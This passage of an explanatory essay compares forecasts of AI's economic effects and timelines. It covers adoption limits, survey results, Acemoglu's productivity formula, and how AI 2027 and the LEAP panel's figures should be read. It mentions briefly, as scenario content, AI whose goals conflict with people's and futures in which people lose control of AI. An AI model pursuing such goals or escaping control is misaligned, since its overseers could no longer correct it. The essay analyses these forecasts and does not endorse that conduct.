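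The premise about outside limits is the most doubtful, since some of those limits exist only because AI is unreliable. An insurer that refuses to cover automated decisions may agree to cover them once AI makes fewer mistakes than staff do. Other limits, such as a law that requires a doctor's signature, would remain however good AI became. The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on this second kind being common and important, and nobody has measured how common it is.

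*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, raises a different objection to the argument from history. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this shows AI will keep spreading as past technologies did. Both sides would expect a slow start, so seeing one wouldn't settle which is right.

The argument that adoption will be slow also applies better to the whole economy than to a single company. In *AI 2027*, the decisive use of AI is inside the AI company OpenBrain, which doesn't need customers, hospitals or courts to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence, because bottlenecks outside the AI limit how powerful systems are built and deployed. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled suggests that adoption inside an AI company can be quick, but it doesn't show that those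 bottlenecks will be overcome.

### The case for speed

Prices are one reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. If an AI agent does a job for $50 and a person does it for $40, few companies will switch. If the agent's price falls to $10, most will at least consider it. Use can therefore jump even when the price falls smoothly. The British scenarios include such an effect, since cheap open-weight models are one reason companies use AI more in Open Frontier than in Slow Burn.

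Agents may also need less reorganisation than electric motors did. In Take-Off, "drop-in remote workers" flood the workforce. A drop-in worker would use the same email and software as the person it replaced and report to the same manager, so the company would not have to redesign anything. But even a human newcomer needs passwords, instructions and somebody to answer for mistakes. In late 2026, leading models also still did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that benchmark scores hide this shortfall because the tasks that are easiest to score tend to be the least like professionals' untidy work.

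Competition can push companies to adopt AI sooner than they would like. If a rival uses AI to cut its prices by 15%, an accountancy firm with a 10% profit margin cannot match it without cutting its own costs. In Transformation Economy, established businesses accept the legal risks of using AI because of pressure from start-ups. Courts and air traffic control services have no such rivals. Adoption is therefore likely to be fast in software and finance and slow in much of the public sector, so in 2030 people who expected fast adoption and people who expected slow adoption could both find plenty of evidence for their view.

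### The future missing from the British set

The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be used more, because reliability increases trust and the number of things AI is good for. It adds that adoption could stay low even if AI is highly capable, if access is very limited or if organisational, legal and cultural barriers persist, in which case fewer people might lose their jobs.

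None of the five futures explores very capable AI that goes largely unused. Whenever capability scores above the minimum, adoption scores at least 4 out of 5. Adoption does not rise exactly with capability, since people use AI slightly less in Take-Off than in Transformation Economy.

In a sixth future, AI might outperform experts at nearly everything while banks, schools and hospitals strictly limited its use. Employment and growth would look much as they do in Slow Burn, but the dangers might be greater because criminals, armed forces and AI companies could use the best systems without such limits. A government that took stable employment as a sign of weak AI would be unprepared for a cyberattack that used these systems.

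The office mentions two other limits on use that could matter in many futures. There may not be enough computing power and energy for everyone, and public trust could be one of the most important factors.

### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast capability and economic effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of invited experts completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team weighted their answers by experience and region. Only two of these economists were on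 the team's list of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists.

Respondents chose between three descriptions of AI in 2030. An ability counted only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as people do.

| Progress by 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days | 47.4% |
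| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks | 14.0% |

Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6% chance and the public gave it 18.1%. The rapid scenario requires robots that can help in any home or factory as well as superhuman AI in office work, so someone who expected the software but not the robots might have chosen the moderate scenario. The estimates may also be slightly out of date. A separate expert panel gave rapid progress a higher probability in February 2026, and by November AI could finish some week-long programming tasks, though not as reliably as the moderate scenario requires.

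The next table gives the median economist's forecasts, first overall and then assuming rapid progress. Growth is the yearly average over five years.

| | Recent level | 2030 overall | 2030 if rapid | 2050 overall | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

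Even with AI that surpasses people at most tasks, the median economist expects economic growth to rise by only about one percentage point. That would still make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in the overall forecast. AI experts expect 5.3% growth by then if progress is rapid, but no group's forecast is close to the 10–20% that Amodei discusses.

Economists expect unemployment of 6% in the rapid scenario, but that rate understates the job losses because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. They expect labour force participation in 2050 to be 4.2 percentage points lower with rapid progress than with slow progress, equivalent to about 10 million lost jobs. They still expect the median household's income to rise after inflation, from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050, while the richest tenth own a growing share of the country's wealth.

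The medians also don't show how unsure the economists are. For growth in 2050 with rapid progress, the typical economist gives a range of 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance that growth is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher. Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have stayed too close to past figures, which the survey displayed prominently.

### Why they expect a lag

In their written explanations, economists most often said that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, and the time it takes to build data centres. Many also expected trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration to offset some of AI's benefits. These would reduce growth however fast AI spread, so a low growth forecast doesn't always imply slow adoption.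 A few thought that very rapid progress might reduce growth by causing unrest or leading many people to leave work.

A reader commenting on *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, thought economists were wrong to picture AI as speeding up existing work. In the reader's view, fleets of robots remove the need for buildings, shifts and layers of management designed around people. But the reader also listed what every such warehouse or farm would need, including new networks, on-site computers and rules for updating software. These changes seem much like rearranging factories around electric motors. AI that fits into existing jobs may spread quickly and bring modest gains, while the largest gains may come only after companies rebuild their workplaces.

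Karger and colleagues also divided the spread of the economists' forecasts for growth in 2030 by source. About 79% came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16%, and disagreement about how capable AI would become accounted for only 0.3%. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people disagree mainly about the AI rather than the economics.

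The figure for capability is tiny partly because economists expect modest effects. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that 13-point gap changes the growth forecast by only 0.13 points. If it raised growth to 30%, the same gap would change the forecast by almost four points. Capability would then matter a great deal, so Cunningham could still be right about people who expect explosive growth.

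### Six policies

Respondents also estimated how six policies would affect growth and labour force participation in 2030. The ranges cover both the overall forecast and the rapid scenario.

| Policy | Effect on yearly growth (points) | Effect on participation (points) | Economists in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for two years | +0.1 to +0.2 | +0.5 to +1 | 71.8% |
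| Unemployment benefit of 75% of former pay for up to 18 months | 0 | 0 | 62.3% |
| Federal spending of 0.4% of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure | +0.2 to +0.3 | 0 | 55.8% |
| A basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 0 | −2 | 37.4% |
| A tax on heavy electricity use by AI, paid out to consumers | 0 | 0 | 30.5% |
| A guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 0 | +1 to +2 | 13.7% |

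Economists expected the job guarantee to bring the most people into work, yet supported it least. Most backed better unemployment benefits even though they expected no effect on growth or participation, and some did so because they thought it would keep society stable. The public was much keener than economists on broad measures, with 57.1% favouring the job guarantee and 47.9% a basic income.

The survey asked about support for retraining without specifying how fast AI would progress, so the 71.8% figure does not show that economists see retraining as the answer to rapid automation. By their own figures, participation in 2030 would be about 2.4 points lower with rapid progress than with slow progress, and retraining would restore only one of those points. Several economists doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI improved.

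They did not expect much action soon, either. They gave the federal AI programme, the most likely policy, a 15% chance of adoption by the end of 2026, and put the basic income and the job guarantee below 1%.

### Acemoglu's calculation

A short formula helps show how much of the disagreement comes from adoption. The economist Daron Acemoglu used it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate AI's effect over ten years on total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital:

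gain = share of tasks affected × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

According to *contra acemoglu on ai*, an online critique, Acemoglu took the first two inputs from earlier studies. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and about 23% of those would be worth automating. The average saving was about 15%, because Acemoglu assumed that AI cut labour costs in those tasks by roughly 27% and that labour made up a little over half of the total cost. *AI Economics* (2026) writes out the labour share as a fourth factor, but the result is the same:

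0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 = 0.0069

That is a gain of 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The inputs reflect AI as it was in about 2023, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision, not language models or agents. The forecast is now mostly of historical interest, but the formula is still useful for seeing how larger inputs would change the gain, as in these invented examples.

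| Inputs | Tasks affected | Worth automating | Cost saving | Gain in ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| More capable AI | 60% | 23% | 15% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Also cheaper and easier to use | 60% | 60% | 15% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Also larger savings | 60% | 60% | 40% | 14.4% | 1.4% |

Tripling what AI can do only triples a very small gain. The gain becomes large only if companies find most of the work worth automating and save a lot by automating it. Timing matters just as much. If the changes in the last row took 30 years instead of ten, they would add less than 0.5% a year. If they took five, they would add about 2.7% a year. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore agree with an optimist about every input and still expect a much slower boom.

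Economists who use similar methods get very different answers. Karger and colleagues mention an estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. That is at least seven times Acemoglu's figure, although both estimates started from what GPT-4 could do.

The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes. *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but sets aside the most important ways AI could affect it. The formula omits new drugs and faster ways of doing science, and the economists in the survey thought AI's help with research had the most potential to raise growth. None of the three factors can exceed 100%, so the most growth the formula can give is a doubling of output in ten years, or about 7% a year. Anyone who expects 10–20% growth must be relying on something else, such as AI that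 makes discoveries or robots that build more robots.

### How much people use AI at work

Karger and colleagues start from an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35% of US work hours in 2024. That share is much lower than ChatGPT's huge number of weekly users might suggest, because the user count includes anyone who asks one question a week. If 40% of workers used AI for 8% of their work time, it would assist only 3.2% of all work hours.

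In 2025 an expert panel forecast that AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030. The median economist in the survey expects 10.1% overall and 24.2% if AI progress is rapid. Reaching 18% would take a more than fivefold rise in six years, whereas the length of task that AI can finish has recently been growing that much about every nine months.

The next table shows the steady growth each forecast would require from 2024, and where use would stand in 2026.

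| Forecast for 2030 | Growth needed per year | Level in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1% (economists, overall) | 20% | 4.8% |
| 18% (expert panel) | 32% | 5.9% |
| 24.2% (economists, if rapid) | 39% | 6.5% |

The three paths are still less than two points apart in 2026, so only a very precise survey could show which one the country was on. The 2024 estimate can't distinguish between them because all three start from it.

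The employment evidence is also inconclusive. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others in which employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other work. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was not linked to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused at least part of it.

Work hours will also become a poorer measure of adoption as agents improve. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 employees use AI for half their time, so AI assists 10% of all hours. If the company then replaces those 20 people with agents, AI does far more of the work, but the share of human hours it assists falls to zero. A low figure in 2030 could therefore mean either that hardly anyone uses AI or that agents have replaced the people who did.

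## Putting probabilities on scenarios

Karger and colleagues asked economists how likely each of three futures was. The British government and the OECD do not say how likely their scenarios for 2030 are. Kokotajlo and colleagues published numerical forecasts alongside *AI 2027* and have publicly revised their dates ever since.

### Should scenarios come with odds?

Planners have good reasons to leave probabilities out. If officials read that one future has a 45% chance and another 8%, most will prepare for the first and ignore the second, which scenarios are supposed to prevent. A set of scenarios also leaves out some possible futures. The first British set kept five of 32 combinations, so the probabilities of those five would add up to less than 100%. Nobody can count how often similar decades turned out one way or another, so a figure such as 12% for Open Frontier would look more exact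 than the judgement behind it.

Forecasters reply that if scenarios come without probabilities, readers will guess the odds themselves, and may guess badly. For example, many people mistook RCP8.5, an unlikely climate pathway, for the expected future.

A decision implies odds, even if nobody writes them down. In the earlier retraining example, the full programme beats the pilot by an average of £3 billion across Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but does worse by £6 billion in Slow Burn and £7 billion in Take-Off. If the three favourable futures are equally likely, and so are the two unfavourable ones, the full programme has the higher expected benefit as long as Slow Burn and Take-Off together have less than about a 32% chance. Officials who choose it on those grounds are assuming that the chance is below that level.

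They don't need an exact figure for every scenario, though. They only have to judge whether the chance of those two futures is above or below about a third, and people who disagree about the details may still agree on that. It makes sense for planners to ignore the odds while they look for weak points in a policy, but somebody should estimate the odds before the government spends the money.

### How detail makes a story convincing

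The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people can wrongly judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In one experiment, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together.

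An invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break with or without an invasion, because every future with both is also a future with a break. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of thinking otherwise the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives a reason for the break, so the longer story is more coherent, even though it requires more things to happen.

Scenario writers often supply reasons like this. The race ending of *AI 2027* depends on at least eight steps, including the theft of a model, a fiftyfold speed-up in AI research and a committee's vote to continue.

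If a scenario has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The whole scenario is therefore unlikely, but a reader who finds every step likely may think that it is likely too.

### What one story can stand for

The calculation is correct only if each 80% is the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. A critic who estimates each step separately and then multiplies will often get too low an answer, because the same conditions can make several steps likely. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is easy, each of the eight steps has a 95% chance, and if it is hard, each has only a 35% chance. Every step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all eight is about 50%, three times the result of multiplying the 80% figures.

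A story can also stand for many similar ones. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in episode *50* of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026) that the team tried to depict what it thought most likely on the biggest questions, such as whether AI would be misaligned and how governments would get involved, but had to fill in details it knew were unlikely. He recalls giving the AI's particular goals a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. But an AI with other goals that conflicted with people's could produce much the same plot, so the general outcome is more likely than this version of it.

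This defence works best if authors explain which futures their story stands for. If *AI 2027* stands for every future in which people lose control of AI, those futures together are much more likely than the story itself, but the stolen model and the fiftyfold speed-up are then only illustrations. Readers could more easily judge a probability for the outcome, with the story as one example of how it could happen.

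Lifland also points out that a writer who picks the most likely event at every step will write too tame a story. Suppose a drastic event, such as a war over Taiwan, has a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so the writer leaves it out. Over 30 months, however, it has a 60% chance of happening at least once. With five independent kinds of drastic event, each with the same monthly chance, at least one is about 99% likely to happen in that time. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* should probably have included more such events, although critics could then have attacked each one as far-fetched.

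The events missing from a smooth story are more likely to delay AI than to speed it up. A war could destroy chip factories in a week, but nothing could double their number that quickly. So AI will probably take longer than it does in the smooth story, even if that story is more likely than any other single one.

### The most likely year and the middle year

Forecasters describe this difference with two terms. The mode is the single most likely outcome, such as the year in which AGI is most likely to arrive. The median is the date by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived. This invented forecast has a mode of 2027 and a median in 2030:

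| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 16% | 22% |
| 2028 | 13% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Later or never | 47% | – |

Someone with this forecast could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive while giving a 78% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of that year. The median is later than the mode because AGI can't arrive much earlier than 2027, but it could arrive decades later or never.

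*AI 2027* came out of a similar forecast. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started writing in early 2024. By the time they published in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told AXRP that changing the dates in the story would have taken a lot of work, and that almost everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, the team called 2027 their modal year and said their medians were somewhat later.

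Scott Alexander, another co-author, described the story differently. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he called it roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly. Both descriptions can be right. In the invented forecast, AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other year, but the chance that it arrives by the end of 2027 is only 22%.

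The team was also unsure how quickly AI would improve once it could do most of a research engineer's job. In the story, AI goes from that point to surpassing all humans at all tasks within about a year. *AI 2027* treats a pace up to five times faster or slower as plausible, so this could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

Several newspapers and magazines got these dates wrong in reports about the team's new forecasting model. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, 2026) lists their mistakes. Some implied that the team had been confident about 2027. *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, among others, compared the mode of the old forecast with a date the new model produced from median inputs. They also attributed that date to Kokotajlo, although the model's website used Lifland's inputs by default. *Inc.* ran a headline saying that Kokotajlo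 had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, but even in the AI 2027 scenario that happens in 2030.

The team wrote to each publication, but only one replied, and it denied any error. Lifland admits that the team had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The year in the title probably added to the confusion.

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. On a like-for-like comparison, between April 2025 and January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's went from 2031 to January 2035.

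### How the dates moved through 2026

The next table gives both forecasters' medians. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates are approximate because the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says only that the medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
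|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median was about the same as in 2021, while Lifland's was more than 25 years earlier. Most of Lifland's change came before *AI 2027* was published. Lifland attributes it partly to having underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests and partly to early results from the team's forecasting model.

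Kokotajlo and Lifland also brought forward their median dates for the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the time horizon METR measures seemed to be doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

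In August AI Futures Project added two more ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers at those companies. A simple version of the second method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. If the speed-up is now *u*, an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of *U*, and the doubling time is *d* months, the wait is

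*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder and a doubling time of five months. These estimates give a wait of about 21 months, until May 2028. The wait depends heavily on the current speed-up, which is hard to measure. In a survey, Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study found a speed-up of at most 1.2, although METR thought its result was too low. A speed-up of 1.2 would lengthen the wait to 33 months.

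All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The same few people chose the inputs for every method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They tried to choose the inputs without seeing the results, but AI Futures Project acknowledges that Lifland had seen the output of the simple speed-up model before choosing inputs for the full version.

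The August forecasts, which are conditional on nobody slowing AI down, were slightly earlier than April's. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts that month, gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, leaving a 20% chance that it arrives later or never. The model had produced 70% and nearly 90% for the same dates, which Halstead thought too confident.

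### An expert panel's three futures

A team of three can easily share blind spots, so it helps to ask a larger and more varied group. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, surveys such a group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies. The institute also surveyed superforecasters and members of the public.

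The experts' views differed little between professions but a great deal within each one. On questions that let experts express uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of their forecasts fell far short of what the heads of leading AI companies were predicting.

One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, in nearly the same terms Karger and colleagues later used. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cancer cures by itself. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which would leave 49% for moderate progress.

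The institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each future best matched the progress that had taken place. The experts were predicting the result of a vote, but the institute published the predicted vote shares as probabilities.

### Why a vote share is not a probability

In an election, a candidate's expected share of the vote is different from their chance of winning. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give that candidate an 80% or 90% chance of winning. Yarrow Bouchard used a similar comparison in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025), and the blogger titotal then worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

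Suppose, much as in titotal's example, that an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid". If it doesn't, 20% of the panel will choose "rapid" anyway, because people judge progress differently. The average share to expect is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

An expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress should answer 36%, because the institute scores answers by the square of their error, which rewards people for giving the average. If it scored them by the size of the error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share the expert considers most likely.

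Running the calculation backwards shows how little the published 23% reveals. Someone who answered 23% could have had any of these beliefs:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Chance of rapid progress that fits an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The published figure equals the expert's own probability in the first row, where the panel always agrees and is always right. It can also match by coincidence if the errors cancel out.

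Many panellists probably didn't do this calculation. The question and its three descriptions ran to three and a half pages, and the instruction was not repeated at the end. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. So some people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others predicted the vote, and nobody can tell the two kinds of answer apart.

The institute corrected its report after talking to titotal. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new wording, in which the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid future and 28% the slow one. The institute still defended the question's design, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which future came true, but anyone can count votes, so it can reward accurate answers. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, added that the question separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what they expect other experts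 to say.

Those are good reasons to ask about the vote, but not to leave out the simpler question. titotal suggests asking panellists how likely they think each future is, and then separately how the panel will vote. The first answer would show what they believe, and the institute could score the second. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence behind it. titotal accepted that, but thought the question important because so few other questions covered AI progress as a whole.

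In a later survey, Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities instead of vote shares, and the economists put the probability of rapid progress at 14%. The panel's 23% came from the vote-share question, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that economists are more sceptical than other experts.

### Is the slow future too fast?

Bouchard had first objected that even the slow future assumes a great deal of progress. There was no option for AI that hardly improved. In the slow future, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and can write songs as good as a major record label's. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Bouchard considered this close to AGI, and put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 at well below one in 1,000.

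Murphy replied that panellists only had to choose the best match. If the slow future is 1 on a scale, the moderate one 2 and the rapid one 3, then anything below 1.5 is closest to "slow", including no progress at all, and anything above 2.5 is closest to "rapid", even if AI can't yet do everything in that description. Panellists who expected AI to stall could therefore still answer, but we can't tell from the answers how many of them expected a stall, or how many expected AI to achieve everything in the rapid future. Murphy agreed that the report should have made the "best match" condition clear.

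Bouchard was more concerned that the descriptions might have changed people's answers. If "slow" already includes robots that load dishwashers, panellists may assume that experts consider such robots the minimum to expect. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, doubted that this had much effect, since the average expert gave "slow" only 28%. But as Bouchard pointed out, nobody can measure the effect of a question's wording by asking only one version of it.

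Wording has greatly affected the answers in other surveys. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people by 2047 when asked about tasks and by 2116 when asked about occupations. In another survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events. The institute could have tested the effect of wording on its three futures by giving half of the panel a version in which "slow" meant almost no progress.

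Murphy said some people had made the opposite complaint, that the slow future had already arrived. Both complaints are understandable because the description combines abilities developing at different speeds. By late 2026 AI could finish some programming tasks that take a person a week, so the programming part no longer looks ambitious. But users of the forecasting website Metaculus, whom Bouchard considers optimistic about AI, didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, though they were forecasting a more precisely defined robot. Separate questions about programming and robots would have avoided the problem, but Murphy worried that longer surveys would lead to poorer answers.

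### Does scenario training make better forecasters?

People who write scenarios often hope that imagining several futures will also improve their forecasts. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, reports a test of this idea in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Volunteers estimated the chances of world political events, such as a leader losing office by a certain date. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned them to scenario training, probability training or no training.

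Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and set them out as decision trees. It also taught them to avoid predicting too much change and to check that the probabilities of competing outcomes didn't add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from different sources, and watch for overconfidence.

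Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if it happens, and 0.98 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

Probability training improved accuracy more than scenario training did, and the researchers stopped offering scenario training as a separate course after the first year. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues reported that training of less than an hour had improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the tournament's four years. If untrained people scored 0.40, trained people would have scored between about 0.36 and 0.38. The later course was mostly about probability, but it kept some of the scenario approach by reminding people to allow for surprises.

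Random assignment makes this better evidence than the anecdotes consultants usually offer in support of scenario planning. But the tournament tested whether scenarios improve forecasts, not whether they help an organisation find weak points in its plans. Most of its questions concerned events within the next year or so, and many had obvious precedents. A forecaster can look up how often leaders lose office, but there is no such record for AI that takes over its own development. The forecaster has to decide whether to compare it with electricity or the Industrial Revolution, or to treat it as unprecedented.

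## How scenarios and forecasts have fared so far

No AI is known to have taken over its own development, but several detailed predictions of it, published between 2021 and 2025, can now be compared with events so far. So can many forecasts by people who expected slower progress.

### Scoring a story before it ends

If a scenario for 2030 gives dates and quantities for earlier developments, readers can start checking it years in advance. One method is to count how many of its claims have come true. This is easy to understand, but a prediction that comes true a month late counts the same as one that never does.

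Kokotajlo and Lifland instead measure how fast events are moving compared with a scenario. Suppose a scenario begins in April 2025 and predicts that a company's revenue will double by April 2026, but it actually doubles by August 2026. Twelve months of predicted progress took sixteen months, so the pace was 75% of the scenario's. They average many such figures and expect the rest of the scenario to happen correspondingly later.

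That last step is the weakest. *AI 2027* describes fairly steady progress at first and then a sudden acceleration, as AI takes over AI research. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts objected that these are two stories, and that the first doesn't imply the second. Someone who rejected the acceleration could have made much the same predictions for 2025. The early score is still some evidence for the acceleration, because a stall in 2025 would have made an acceleration in 2027 very unlikely.

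Some claims can't be scored yet. The scenario's two endings haven't diverged, and many of its crucial events happen in secret inside one company, so outsiders might not know if they had occurred. The British and OECD scenario sets give no probabilities, so readers can only check whether any of their futures has become impossible and whether the world is heading toward one they left out.

### The grades its authors gave AI 2027

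AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) appeared in February and put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The grade combined 15 numerical predictions about benchmarks, time horizons, money, computing power and the speed of AI research. The results were mixed:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
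| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The last row is one of the scenario's verbal claims, which did not count towards the 65%. The project judged most of these verbal claims to be on pace.

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly growing as expected. To keep those seven from dominating, the project averaged by category and found that progress was at 58–66% of the expected pace, depending on the kind of average. Counting every prediction equally gave the project's own predictions a higher score, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For example, if all seven compute predictions were at 100% of the expected pace and the other eight, in four categories,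 were at 50%, the average over predictions would be 73%, but the average over the five categories would be 60%. Averaging by category is sensible because the main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of compute will make AI.

Other scores depended on what they were compared with. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasting model behind the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph the team originally published, which contained an error.

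The lowest score was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. Second Thoughts described this as the most important part of the forecast and pointed out that it had scored only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the team had mainly changed its estimate of the starting point. In a made-up example, the team estimates that AI made research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and predicts that it will make it 1.5 times as fast a year later. It then lowers its starting estimate to 1.14 and puts the current figure at 1.34. The speed-up has grown by 0.04 from the old starting point instead of the predicted 0.2, which gives a score of 20%. It has grown by 0.2 from the new one, as predicted. Kokotajlo's defence works for the rate of growth, but the speed-up itself was still lower than the scenario had predicted.

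If progress ran at 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, the take-off it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario begins 21 months before the start of 2027, and that much progress would take about 32 months at the slower pace. The project also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved its estimate of the take-off to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

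### A better grade in August, and a surprise in November

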